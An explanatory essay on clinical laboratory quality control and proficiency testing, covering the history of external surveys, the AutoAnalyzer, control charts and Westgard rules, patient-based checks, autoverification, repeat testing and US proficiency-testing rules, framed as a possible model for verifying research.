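# Automated clinical laboratories and proficiency testing as a model for verifying research

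## Why did clinical laboratories need outside checks, and how were they automated?

A clinical laboratory measures substances such as glucose and cholesterol, called analytes, in blood, urine and other specimens so that doctors can diagnose and treat patients. Machines now make most of these measurements, in enormous numbers, and staff rarely repeat one by hand before a doctor acts on it. Instead, they test the measuring process by running control materials, which are stable samples with expected values, alongside patients' specimens. This is called internal quality control. A few times a year, an outside body also sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores their results. Americans call this proficiency testing, while much of the rest of the world calls it external quality assessment.

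The arrangement is a practical solution to the problem of trusting findings that are too numerous to check one at a time. Scientific research has a similar problem, and AI systems that do research add to it. Whether the laboratories' solution would also work for research depends on its details and on what its inventors designed it to catch.

### The surveys of the 1940s

In the early twentieth century, there were only a few simple laboratory tests, and physicians mostly did them for their own hospital patients, according to *In Pursuit of Excellence*, a history of the College of American Pathologists (Wagner, Carson and colleagues, 1997). By the 1940s, many hospitals had a laboratory where technicians measured, filtered and heated samples and compared colors by hand. Doctors had little way to judge whether the results were accurate.

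Shortly after the Second World War, a small group of Philadelphia pathologists began exchanging unknown samples to see how well their results agreed. One of them, F. William Sunderman, prepared the samples and analyzed the results. According to WSLH Proficiency Testing's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*, the group used serum that nobody had evaluated beforehand. If so, they could tell that laboratories disagreed but not which was right. The results were bad enough that the state medical society asked for a wider check.

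That check was the 1946 Pennsylvania survey, which Sunderman ran and published with William Belk the following year as *A Survey of the Accuracy of Chemical Analyses in Clinical Laboratories*. This time Sunderman prepared the solutions carefully, so that each answer could be scored against an expected value. The value that a scheme treats as the right answer is called the assigned value, and it is harder to settle for real serum than for sugar in water. Wagner and colleagues list seven analytes, sent out in two mailings: hemoglobin, glucose, urea nitrogen, chloride, calcium, total protein and albumin.

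Later accounts differ on the size of the exercise. Eckfeldt, in *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, counts 59 laboratories and 24 samples. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, give 12 samples and place some of the laboratories in New Jersey and Delaware. Two mailings of 12 samples would explain both counts. Nobody disputes the result. Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, report that on average about 15 percent of the answers were gross errors, around 50 percent were unsatisfactory and 35 percent were satisfactory. No laboratory got everything right. Bachner (1995), in *Summary of Workshop 1*, judged the scatter in the results wide enough to put the same patient on very different courses of treatment.

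Belk's committee then asked the pathologists why they had done so poorly. Nearly 80 percent named a shortage of technicians and poor training among those they had, and more than half named poor equipment. These answers deserve some skepticism, because the pathologists had just failed a test and were blaming staff and budgets. But they show that the profession thought the problem was mostly human error at the bench.

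The College of American Pathologists, a professional body formed in December 1946 with Sunderman on its first board, extended the idea nationwide. In 1947 its standards committee proposed a survey of 100 to 200 laboratories. The samples went out in 1949 to 650 laboratories, and about 500 replied. Each laboratory received glucose, urea, chloride and calcium in water, and cholesterol in chloroform, all at two concentrations. The answers varied so much that the board withheld the results until it could offer laboratories a way to improve. The board also feared that outsiders would misread the figures and use them against pathologists, according to the College's *First CAP Chemistry Survey*.

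The remedy offered was standard solutions of glucose and urea nitrogen, which laboratories could use from late 1951 to calibrate their methods. Three independent analysts measured each batch, and the College certified it only if their results agreed within fixed limits. A second national survey in 1953 or 1954 (Wagner and colleagues give both dates) drew 473 replies from 562 laboratories and showed little or no improvement. This may not have been a fair test of the solutions, since only members of the College could buy them until 1955.

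In 1949 the Virginia Pathology Society asked Sunderman for monthly samples, and the service he built eventually reached more than 1,000 laboratories. The College made its own surveys regular in the early 1960s. By 2001, according to Eckfeldt, they covered more than 25,000 laboratories and 500 analytes.

### Skeggs's machine

Leonard Skeggs, a biochemist, took charge of the chemistry laboratory at a Veterans Administration hospital in Cleveland in 1948. In *Leonard T. Skeggs, PhD* (2000), he recalled soon learning from control samples that his four technicians' results were unreliable and often misleading, and spending many hours wondering how to automate the work. He then had the idea of doing the analyses in flowing streams. The pathologist he worked for lent him $5,000, and he spent $1,500 on building the machine and the rest on legal expenses. Technicon, an instrument company in New York,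 released it in 1956 as the AutoAnalyzer, and Skeggs described the method in a journal the next year. Chemists had owned labor-saving devices for decades, including one from 1875 that washed filtrates unattended, but *The first 110 years of laboratory automation* (2012) counts the clinical analyzers of the 1950s among the first true stand-alone automation in any laboratory.

Skeggs kept the chemistry of the manual methods but mechanized the handling. Hainline (1963), in *Automation in the Clinical Chemistry Laboratory*, describes a glucose test on the machine. The operator fills thimble-sized plastic cups with blood and sets them in order on a turntable. A hooked tube dips into each cup for a fixed time, so it draws the same volume from each. Between cups, the tube lifts and draws in air, which separates each specimen from the next.

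A pump moves the liquids and air with rollers that squeeze a row of flexible tubes against a plate. The rollers pass over every tube at the same speed, so a wider tube delivers more liquid. The operator measures the liquids once, by choosing tube widths, while a technician with a pipette would have to measure them for every specimen. One tube brings in the blood, another brings in a reagent, and a third adds a steady train of air bubbles that cut the stream into short segments. The bubbles help each segment mix and help stop liquid from clinging to the tube walls, where it could contaminate the next specimen.

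The stream next enters a dialyzer, a pair of plates with matching spiral grooves and a thin cellophane membrane between them. Glucose passes through the membrane into a second stream, which contains yellow potassium ferricyanide. Proteins, which would interfere with the test, stay behind and go to waste. The second stream then spends about seven minutes in glass coils inside a bath at 95°C, where the glucose turns the ferricyanide colorless in proportion to the amount of glucose. Finally, the liquid enters a colorimeter, where it flows through a small cell between a lamp and a photocell. A circuit compares that photocell with another that receives the lamp's light directly, and a pen traces the changes on moving chart paper. Each specimen leaves a peak, and the operator matches peaks to patients by their order on the turntable.

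To convert peaks into concentrations, the operator also loads cups of standard solution, whose concentrations are known, and draws a curve from their peaks. If the height of a patient's peak is halfway between those of the 100 and 200 milligrams per deciliter standards, the patient's glucose is about 150, provided the curve is nearly straight between those two points.

Every result in the run therefore depends on the standards. If a standard labeled 100 actually contains 90, a patient whose glucose is 90 will get a result of 100, and everyone else's result will also be about 11 percent too high. This kind of consistent error in one direction is called bias. Imprecision is the random scatter between repeated measurements of the same thing, and a machine can have very little of it and still have a large bias. Laboratories run control materials as well as standards because a control from a different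 source can show that the scale set by the standards is off.

According to the Royal College of Pathologists' *Object 48*, most manual tests had needed a team of technicians, while the AutoAnalyzer needed only one to run up to sixty samples an hour. Hainline put the practical figure nearer fifty patients' specimens, because standards and blanks took up some of the cups. Skeggs's later machines were much faster, and the last did 20 analyses on a new sample every 20 seconds, or 3,600 results an hour.

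Hainline was enthusiastic about automation but warned that users tend to leave the monitoring to the machine. He thought that an instrument giving wrong results generally shows definite signs that trained workers can recognize, for example in the shape of the pen's tracing. That seems right for a faltering pump, but much less so for a weak standard, because the tracing still shows a clean row of peaks.

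Outside testing was already ten years old when the AutoAnalyzer went on sale. Pathologists had begun it because laboratories working by hand disagreed with each other, and Skeggs began automating because control samples had shown him much the same problem in his own laboratory. Sunderman's test samples were designed without machines in mind, but they worked for machines too, because scoring depends only on the answer and not on who or what produced it. They may even have suited machines better. An occasional test sample has a fair chance of catching a bad standard or a worn tube, which shifts the result for every specimen until someone fixes it, but it will usually miss a technician's slip, which often spoils only one.

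### The laws of 1967 and 1988

For two decades all of this was voluntary. In 1965 the broadcaster Walter Cronkite presented a CBS program on poor work at some mail-order laboratories, and bills in Congress followed. David Sencer, the director of the federal center that later became the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told a Senate subcommittee that more than 25 percent of the results in proficiency studies were erroneous. In *Quality Clinical Laboratory Services for the American People*, a 1970 article from the same center, Brooke reported that some groups thought the figure too high and others too low. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 required a federal license for laboratories that did business across state lines, and its regulations stressed proficiency testing and internal quality control. Doctors who tested their own patients remained outside nearly all regulation,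 although Brooke put their share at more than 300 million tests. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 went much further, requiring proficiency testing for every laboratory that performs tests on a regulated list. "Waived" tests, which include some of the most common blood glucose checks, are exempt. For most of the listed analytes, a laboratory must now take part in at least three rounds a year, of five samples each, and must treat those samples as it treats patients' specimens.

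### From the order to the report

A laboratory test has three stages. In the pre-analytical stage, a doctor with a question chooses and orders a test, and someone draws the blood, labels it and prepares it. The analytical stage is the measurement itself. In the post-analytical stage, the laboratory verifies and reports the result, and the doctor acts on it. Peterson and colleagues compared this sequence with the path of a proficiency sample, which skips the early steps and the last ones. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, made the comparison step by step for the New York State health department, roughly as follows.

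| Step | Patient's specimen | Proficiency sample |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A doctor orders the test | A regulator or testing scheme orders it |
| Source | One person | A large pool |
| Transport | Within or between institutions | By mail |
| Identity | One fairly anonymous tube among many | Usually recognizable as a test |
| Errors before analysis | Patient preparation, collection, spinning the blood | Dissolving a dried sample |
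| Analysis and calculation | Usually routine | Should be routine |
| Reporting | Usually electronic | Usually manual |
| Use of the result | Care of the patient | Grading of the laboratory |

Rej found that proficiency-testing samples and patient specimens were handled in nearly the same way only during analysis and calculation. A laboratory could therefore routinely mix up patients' tubes and still earn a perfect score on its proficiency tests.

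### Redoing the work, or testing the process

The obvious way to check a result is to repeat the work and compare the results, which auditors call re-performance. New York tried this with real patients' specimens. At annual inspections, state staff collected portions of two sera that each laboratory had already analyzed for cholesterol or for the drug theophylline. They froze the portions and measured them again by a reference method, a slow and highly accurate procedure that laboratories use to set values for others. More than 200 laboratories took part. Rej reports that 88 percent of the original cholesterol results fell within 10 percent of the reference value. But the original results put 13 specimens in too low a risk category and 7 in too high a one. A sample from a testing scheme could not have exposed these errors about particular patients.

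If a technician repeats a test on the same machine with the same weak standard, the second result will agree with the first, and both will be wrong. New York avoided this by repeating tests with a different and better method, but that is slow, and American laboratories were already doing an estimated 1.3 billion tests a year when Brooke wrote, too many to repeat them all.

Testing the process takes far less work than checking every result. The laboratory analyzes a sample with an expected value, and if the result is right, one can infer that other results from the same process are probably right too. Three rounds of five samples make fifteen a year for each analyte, which an AutoAnalyzer running fifty specimens an hour would finish in eighteen minutes. Trusting the rest of the year's results means assuming that the process treated patients' specimens as it treated the test samples, and that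 it has not changed since. It can easily change between mailings, so laboratories depend on the controls they run themselves every day to stop a wrong result before it reaches a doctor.

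## How does a laboratory decide to release a result without repeating the test by hand?

Nobody can tell from a number alone whether the measurement went well. James Westgard gives the example of a result of 247 in *QC*, an introduction to quality control for laboratory workers. There is nothing to compare the result with if it came from a patient, but if it came from a control material that usually gives between 240 and 260, the method is probably working as usual. Much of what laboratories do before releasing a result builds on this comparison.

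### The control chart

Staff measure a new control material at least 20 times under ordinary conditions. They calculate the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results scatter. Suppose the mean is 250 and the standard deviation is 5. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve, about 95 percent of later results should fall within two standard deviations of the mean, between 240 and 260, and 99.7 percent within three, between 235 and 265. The staff draw these limits as lines on a chart and plot each new control result. When a result breaks the laboratory's chosen rule, they reject the run, report no patients' results from it and look for the cause.

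Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed such charts for factories and set out the theory in a 1931 book. Two pathologists, Levey and Jennings, brought them into clinical laboratories in 1950. They measured a patient's specimen twice. *QC Past, Present and Future* (Westgard, 2011) explains that the average of the two results was of little use on a chart because it varied from patient to patient, but the gap between them showed the method's imprecision. In 1952 Henry and Segalove replaced the single patient's specimen with a pool of patients' samples that stayed stable for longer, and plotted one measurement at a time. Laboratories now call this later version a Levey-Jennings chart.

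The center line is usually the laboratory's own past average, so the chart detects changes from that average. If the method was already reading 10 percent too high during the first 20 measurements, the center line includes that bias, and later points with the same bias will look normal. An expected value from outside the laboratory can expose the bias, but only if the control sample behaves on that instrument as patients' blood does, and it doesn't always.

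Automation made control charts more important. Westgard told the journalist Anne Paxton (2014) that technicians who did a test by hand had some confidence in their own skill, but once a machine did the test, they needed another way to know the result was right. Laboratories commonly set the limits on these charts at two standard deviations from the mean. About 4.5 percent of control results from a method that is working properly fall outside those limits by chance, which is tolerable for one test.

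False alarms became much less tolerable when analyzers began running many tests on each specimen at once. Technicon's machines grew from 6 tests to 12 and then 20 during the 1960s and 1970s. If 12 tests have one control each and their random errors are independent, the chance that all 12 controls stay within the limits is 0.9545 to the twelfth power, or 0.57. A run with nothing wrong therefore raises at least one false alarm about 43 percent of the time. With 20 tests, the figure is about 61 percent. Westgard remembered roughly even odds that some test would be out of control on any given run. Each repeat tied up the whole machine, because the operator could not run one test alone.

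With limits of three standard deviations, only about 3 percent of sound runs of 12 tests would raise a false alarm. But these limits also miss many real errors. Suppose a new bottle of reagent raises every result by 10, or two standard deviations. The control results now scatter around 260, one standard deviation below the upper limit of 265, so only about 16 percent of them will cross it. On average, the alarm takes about six control measurements to go off, and the laboratory releases shifted results in the meantime.

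### Combining the rules

Westgard began looking for a better procedure during a sabbatical in Sweden in 1976 and 1977. He and his colleagues used a computer to simulate control rules from industry, and in 1981 they published a procedure that combines several of them. Under this procedure, a single control result more than two standard deviations from the mean is only a warning to check recent control results more carefully. Staff reject the run if those results break any of five stricter rules.

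The second rule in the table below shows why this helps. When a method is working properly, two consecutive results fall beyond the same two-standard-deviation limit in about one pair in a thousand. If the method's results shift by two standard deviations, half of them fall beyond the limit in that direction, so one pair in four breaks the rule. Consecutive moderately high results can therefore be good evidence of a shift even when none is extreme.

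Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020), in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, simulated a million measurements for each size of shift and added the rules one at a time. The figures below are the percentage of control measurements that triggered an alarm when the laboratory runs one control material.

| Rule added | Staff reject the run when | False alarms with no shift | Alarms after a shift of 2 standard deviations |
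|---|---|---|---|
| One beyond 3 | One result is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | 0.27% | 15.8% |
| Two beyond 2 | Two in a row are more than 2 standard deviations away, on the same side | 0.36% | 24.0% |
| Four beyond 1 | Four in a row are more than 1 standard deviation away, on the same side | 0.46% | 28.9% |
| Ten on one side | Ten in a row are on the same side of the mean | 0.55% | 29.1% |
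| Opposite extremes | One result is more than 2 standard deviations high and another more than 2 low | 0.63% | 29.1% |

Using the full set of rules cuts the average wait for an alarm from about six control measurements to between three and four, but slightly more than doubles the false alarms. Nearly all the gain comes from the first two additions. Walker and colleagues doubt that the last two rules are worthwhile, at least for finding shifts. The rule on opposite extremes is meant to detect increased scatter, so it would not be expected to find a shift. Walker and colleagues also note that running averages of the control results can detect shifts better and with fewer false alarms, but that clinical laboratories rarely use them.

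Whether a detection rate of 29 percent is good enough depends on how much error the test can tolerate. If doctors can accept an error of 10 percent, a shift in the example above becomes dangerous at 25, or five standard deviations. The simple three-standard-deviation rule catches a shift of that size about 98 percent of the time on the first control. Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, advises laboratories to aim for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a medically important error, with no more than 5 percent false rejections. He thinks a single rule often achieves this on today's very precise analyzers. A less precise test needs more rules or more controls.

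Adding rules does not by itself make a method better. Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*, followed the software's advice for five blood proteins over two months. Average imprecision was 4.2 percent both before and after. The technicians found the rules about long runs of results on one side of the mean hard to follow, although they started paying more attention to their controls. The study was short, and the reagents changed partway through. It also measured the instrument's performance, which is a rather indirect test of whether the new rules detect more faults.

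Even the best control rule can't detect a problem until the next control is run. On the AutoAnalyzer, operators ran controls after the standards and again at the end of the batch, because the pump wore down its tubes and results could drift within an hour. Modern analyzers are far more stable, but they report results continuously, so many results can leave the laboratory before the next control. American regulations set a default minimum of two levels of control a day, and Westgard complained to Paxton that laboratories had come to treat it as a maximum. From 2003, regulators also let laboratories with certain self-checking devices run outside controls only once a month after 10 days without trouble. Westgard objected that 10 stable days cannot show that a device will stay stable for 30.

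### Checks that use patients' own results

Controls also don't reveal most problems that occur before a specimen reaches the analyzer. Patients' results, which the laboratory already has, can reveal some of what controls miss.

The simplest method, the delta check, compares a result with the same patient's previous one. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* credits Nosanchuk and Gottman with proposing it in 1974 to find specimens labeled with the wrong patient's name, and Ladenson with putting it on a computer. The laboratory has to decide how large a change is suspicious. Many use the reference change value:

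reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVA² + CVI²)

Here CVA is the method's imprecision and CVI is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages. The √2 accounts for the scatter in each of the two results, and 1.96 sets the limit so that about 95 percent of chance differences fall within it. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, give these values as 7.0 and 7.7 percent for free thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, which makes the limit about 29 percent. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, which varies much more within a person, the limit is about 62 percent, so a result could be wrong by half and still pass.

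Some analytes reveal a swapped tube much better than others. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) gives the variation in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, as 4.4 percent within one person and 16.2 percent between people. For potassium, the figures are 3.9 and 5.3 percent. If two patients' tubes are swapped, their creatinine results will often look wrong beside their earlier results, but either potassium result could belong to almost anyone.

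MedicalLab Management (2016) reported that a College of American Pathologists study had found the delta check less effective at detecting misidentified specimens than people had traditionally thought. A real change in a patient's health can also trigger the check as easily as an error can. When many patients' results fail the check at about the same time, an instrument fault becomes a more likely explanation. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that uses this pattern by tracking the share of recent checks that failed.

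Laboratories can also average results across patients, as Hoffmann and Waid proposed in 1965. One patient's result may be high because the patient is ill, but the average over a steady stream of patients should stay roughly level, so a lasting rise suggests that the test method has shifted. Averaging could help detect slow drift, which can be too small for ordinary controls to detect for long periods, according to *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data*.

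A case from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing shows how tracking patients' results could reveal a fault that routine controls miss. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control*, tracked the share of people who tested positive for an antibody against the thyroid. Among people having routine health checks, that share had averaged 11.0 percent, but it rose to 30.0 percent in June 2024 and 52.5 percent in July. The twice-daily controls stayed within their limits throughout, and the new batch of reagent had passed a comparison with the old one on 10 patients' specimens. The staff found small clots in the reagent and large differences between vials. They replaced the batch, recalled reports and retested patients. But the alarm came from a retrospective analysis, after the laboratory had tested thousands of people with the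 bad batch.

Averages across patients are much less sensitive to small shifts, because patients differ so much from one another. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 384,730 creatinine results from three identical analyzers in one hospital. The researchers added a simulated error of 5.28 micromoles per liter to one machine's results, when typical results were near 70. A conventional running average flagged only 6.8 percent of the affected results. Leaving out departments with unusually high or variable creatinine, such as the kidney wards, raised this to 15.6 percent. Dividing one machine's running average by another's raised it to 28.8 percent, because changes in the mix of patients affected both machines and partly canceled out. The ratio method also produced more false alarms. The three machines shared the same batches of reagents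 and calibrators, so a bad batch would presumably shift all three and leave the ratio near one.

### Release by software

In autoverification, software applies such checks to each result and releases those that pass them all, so a specialist reviews only the rest. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the system at a Turkish university hospital that does about 270,000 tests a month. The system runs all its rules at the same time and stops any result that breaks even one.

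| Rule | The software withholds a result when |
|---|---|
| Internal quality control | The latest controls break one of the combined rules |
| Analyzer warning | The instrument reports a clot, contamination from the previous specimen or a mechanical fault |
| Serum indices | Burst red cells, bilirubin or fat in the specimen could interfere with the test |
| Critical value | The result may signal an emergency, so someone must call the doctor |
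| Measuring range | The result lies outside the range that the instrument can measure reliably |
| Consistency | Related results conflict, such as a direct bilirubin higher than the total |
| Delta check | The result differs too much from one in the past 90 days: 5 percent for sodium, 95 percent for C-reactive protein |
| Release limits | The result lies outside the normal range or a treatment threshold, usually with some added allowance for error |

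The consistency rules can detect particular accidents. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, an additive that stops clotting and usually comes as a potassium salt. If a little EDTA gets into the wrong tube, measured potassium rises and calcium falls, so the software withholds a potassium result above 7 millimoles per liter when calcium is also low. A very low glucose with a high potassium suggests that the specimen waited too long, because blood cells in the tube keep consuming glucose and leaking potassium. Control materials can't reveal either accident because they aren't drawn from patients.

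The system released 71.1 percent of individual results automatically but only 21 percent of whole tubes, so someone still looked at part of the report for about four tubes in five. Probabilities multiply across the tests in a tube, which was also a problem with the early analyzers. If each result had an independent 71.1 percent chance of passing, a tube with five tests would pass only 18 percent of the time. Similarly, Çinpolat cites a 64 percent chance that a healthy person who has 20 tests will get at least one result outside the normal range. The rates also varied widely by test. LDL cholesterol passed 97.7 percent of the time, but glucose passed only 47.9 percent of the time, mainly because the laboratory often did not know whether the patient had fasted.

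The thyroid system that Gao and colleagues built, at the same Beijing hospital as the faulty antibody reagent, passed 75.2 percent of 57,488 specimens in its first three months. They then widened some limits that had proved too strict, and the rate rose to 77.8 percent. Median time to a result fell from 122 to 89 minutes. After the limits were widened, 70 percent of rejections came from results outside preset ranges, 26 percent from delta checks, and only 3.6 percent from instrument or control alarms. So the software mostly sends people the results that look unusual. A wrong result that looks ordinary will tend to pass, for instance if a bias turns a high value into a normal one.

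Çinpolat could not calculate how often such errors get through, because nobody had compared the software's decisions with a specialist's for every sample. During about six months of trials, though, staff monitored the software's decisions alongside the results and found one fault. Small disturbances, such as unstable voltage or changes in the water supply, were slightly altering sodium and other electrolyte results, and the software kept approving them because its limits were too wide. The laboratory then tightened the limits.

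Gao and colleagues looked for errors that the software had missed during a five-day trial before the launch. According to their methods, senior technologists reviewed every result, but their findings cover only a sample of 151 of the 4,540 specimens that had passed, about one in 30. The reviewers found no errors in the sample, but by the usual statistical convention the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. At that rate, about 850 of the 43,224 specimens that passed in the first three months would have had errors. The real number may well be far lower, but the sample was too small to show it. In the main phase, they followed up only a sample of the specimens that the software had stopped.

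The reviewers also read results without measuring the blood again, so they too could miss a wrong value that looked plausible. They are also an uncertain standard. Çinpolat cites an earlier study in which seven reviewers' agreement with a set of autoverification rules ranged from minimal to moderate. Rimac and colleagues recommend choosing limits that most of the laboratory's reviewers already use, partly so that staff will accept the system. This makes the software more consistent than the people it replaces, but it probably also misses any errors that those reviewers all tend to miss.

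### Is it unnecessary to repeat a test?

Many laboratories still repeat a test before calling the doctor if the result is critical, meaning abnormal enough to suggest that the patient's life is in danger. The practice began when instruments were much less precise. Researchers have since compared first results with repeats in several studies, and most recommend dropping routine repeats.

Deetz, Nolan and Scott (2012), in *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices*, examined 25,553 repeats of 30 chemistry tests at a large hospital. They counted an error when the first result differed from the verified one by more than proficiency testing allows. They found 668 errors, or 2.6 percent, of which only 102 involved values within the instrument's measuring range. Niu, Yan and colleagues (2013), in *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values*, report that 52 of those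 102 were blood gases and only one was an electrolyte such as sodium or potassium. The laboratory's computer had selected results for repeat testing because they were unusual, so these rates do not describe the laboratory's work as a whole.

Niu and colleagues repeated 601 of their own critical results. Large differences appeared in 12 of the 572 results within the measuring range (2.1 percent) and 12 of the 29 outside it (41.4 percent). Most of the second group were extremely high glucose results. Repeating the test helped with those specimens because the staff first diluted them to bring them within the measuring range, which made the second measurement better than the first. One result rose from 70.7 to 96.3 millimoles per liter.

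They concluded that repeating results within the range is unnecessary, which seems a little strong. In 5 of the 12 large differences within the range, the second result was no longer critical. One patient's potassium, for example, went from 2.49 to 3.00, when anything under 2.5 counted as critical. Such cases made up fewer than one in 100 of the repeats, and the first result may sometimes have been the better one, but doctors act fastest on critical results.

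*Utility of repeat testing of critical values* (Lehman, Howanitz and colleagues, 2014) collected pairs of initial and repeat results from 86 laboratories for glucose, potassium, white blood cells and platelets. According to the summary in *Critical lab results* (Higgins, 2014), participants judged only 0.3 percent of the glucose pairs significantly different, and the repeat was still critical in more than 99 percent of cases. "Significantly different" was a loose standard. *Critical value repeats* (Paxton, 2010) reports that only about a fifth of the chemistry sections had a written policy on it, and most of the others left the judgment to whoever was verifying the results.

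About 61 percent of the laboratories still always repeated critical chemistry results. Repeating delayed the results by a median of at least 10 to 14 minutes in a quarter of laboratories. One laboratory in five knew of a case in the past year in which doctors believed that waiting for a repeat had harmed a patient's care. In a Nigerian survey, *Critical values notification*, 66 of the 69 laboratories that notified doctors of critical results also repeated them first, and eight of the 66 then reported the least severe value.

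The largest count comes from *Factors associated with analytical errors in blood chemistry tests* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 18 million tests from 2018 to mid-2022. Staff had repeated 58,637 of them after an alert, and in 1.66 percent of these the first result was an error by the study's definition. The rate was 0.18 percent for sodium and 19.67 percent for carbon dioxide. But carbon dioxide escapes from an open tube, so the two results may differ because the specimen changed before the second measurement, not because the first result was wrong.

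Agreement between a result and its repeat doesn't show that the first result was right, because if the calibration standard is weak, both carry the same bias. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the bias along with the true value, leaving only the difference between the two random errors. Levey and Jennings's duplicates had the same limitation. A second analyzer can help if its calibration and reagents differ. In the 86-laboratory study, more than 90 percent of laboratories had a backup for chemistry, but 79.2 percent usually repeated chemistry tests on the original analyzer.

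These studies give good evidence that modern chemistry analyzers are precise within their measuring range, which supports dropping most routine repeats. They give little evidence about whether the analyzers are accurate, and 99 percent agreement between first and repeat results does not mean 99 percent accuracy. Laboratories that stop repeating tests depend even more on their controls and on outside testing.

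The case for dropping repeats is also weaker away from the main laboratory. *When Less Is Better* (Geaghan, 2015) describes a study of bedside glucose meters, which test a drop of blood from the finger. Only 54.9 percent of repeat tests on very high or very low results agreed with the first result within the set limits. The researchers suspected problems in collecting the drop and recommended always repeating critical results. Agreement was better when the same person or the same meter did the repeat, but this could be because both measurements shared a fault.

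### Where people still do the work again

For some tests, people still look at the specimen. An automated blood counter identifies cells by simple physical signals, and it can misclassify a clump of platelets and report far too few platelets. When the counter flags a possible clump, or cells it cannot classify, a technologist may spread a drop of the blood on a slide and examine it under a microscope. This works better than running the tube again because it uses a different method, which lets a person see the clump. The counter would probably make the same error again. Howanitz told Paxton that his laboratory had stopped repeating blood counts except when a patient appeared to have leukemia or lymphoma for the first time.

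US law also requires human rescreening of some cervical smears. A trained technologist searches each slide for abnormal cells, which may be very few among many thousands of normal ones. Regulations under the 1988 amendments require a second qualified person to examine at least 10 percent of the cases that each technologist has called negative. The sample must include some cases chosen at random and some from women at high risk, and the laboratory cannot report those cases until the second examination is complete. The regulations also limit each person to screening 100 slides a day, because a tired screener may miss abnormal cells.

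Control charts do not suit slide reading well. A laboratory can measure the same pool of serum every morning, but a technologist who saw the same slide every morning would soon remember it. Errors also vary from slide to slide, so reading one slide correctly gives less assurance about the next than a good glucose control gives about the next tube. And when a technologist misses a cancer, the report is normal, so nobody has a reason to look again.

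Rescreening 10 percent of negative slides at random would find at most about 10 percent of the missed abnormalities. For the other 90 percent of slides, the laboratory relies on what the sample shows about the technologist. When a woman's new smear shows a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the regulations also require the laboratory to re-examine any of her negative smears from the previous five years that it still holds. If the second reading would change her present treatment, the laboratory must tell her doctor and issue an amended report.

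## How is a laboratory tested from outside, and who decides the right answer?

A laboratory's own checks mostly compare its results with its earlier results, so they can miss a bias that was there from the start. Proficiency testing compares its results with an outside value, which may come from one of the most accurate methods in chemistry or may only be the average of other laboratories that use the same machine. Passing against that average shows only that the laboratory agrees with the others, which may share its bias.

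### One round of testing

Only nonprofit organizations, government agencies and their agents may run the proficiency testing schemes that satisfy American law. About 36,000 laboratories had to enroll in one as of January 2020, according to *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), a revision of the rules by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge.

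For a glucose test, the scheme, or a manufacturer working for it, pools serum from many donors and adds glucose to some of it, so that the five samples cover the range doctors see in patients. The maker usually adds preservatives or freeze-dries the serum so that it keeps in the mail. The scheme must also make sure all the vials of a sample are alike, because otherwise two laboratories could get different answers and both be right.

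The laboratory must treat these samples like patients' specimens, so its usual staff run them with the usual methods, and no more times than they would run a patient's. The analyst and the laboratory's director sign a statement that the samples were tested this way. Staff may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline, and a laboratory that deliberately sends a sample elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year. These requirements appear in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the government's online text of the rules, as it stood in August 2026.

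After the deadline, the scheme sets the assigned value, marks each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and has up to 60 days to report the scores. A laboratory with a faulty method could therefore keep reporting patients' results for two months or more before it learns its score.

For most analytes the pass mark is 80 percent, or four acceptable answers out of five. Blood group typing requires 100 percent, since a transfusion of the wrong group can kill. A late report scores zero. After one failed round, the laboratory must correct the problem and keep a record of what it did. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, the agency can order training or, in worse cases, suspend the laboratory's right to do that test. A suspension lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two rounds in a row before it can resume the test.

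### How close is close enough?

CMS revised the limits partly because instruments had become more accurate and precise since 1992. The new limits took effect in practice on January 1, 2025, the date CMS (2023) set in a later notice. The table compares some of them with the old limits, which come from the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) and PocketLaw's *Routine chemistry*, a copy of the earlier text. Where a limit has two parts, the larger applies.

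| Analyte | Allowed difference before 2025 | Allowed difference now |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 10% or 6 mg/dL | 8% or 6 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | 15% or 0.3 mg/dL | 10% or 0.2 mg/dL |
| Cholesterol | 10% | 10% |
| Triglycerides | 25% | 15% |
| Alkaline phosphatase | 30% | 20% |
| Potassium | 0.5 mmol/L | 0.3 mmol/L |
| Sodium | 4 mmol/L | 4 mmol/L |
| Hemoglobin A1c | No federal limit | 8% |

These limits are judgments about how much error doctors and laboratories can accept, and people judge differently. CAP (the College of American Pathologists) grades each hemoglobin A1c result twice, once against the federal limit of 8 percent and once against its own limit of 6 percent. Ricós and colleagues report that in the 1990s the limits for cholesterol in European schemes ranged from 3 to 18 percent, depending on the organizer.

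Many schemes also report a z-score, which expresses a laboratory's error in standard deviations:

z = (x − X) / s

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and s is the standard deviation the scheme uses for that sample, often calculated from the participants' results. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score above 3 or below −3 is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning.

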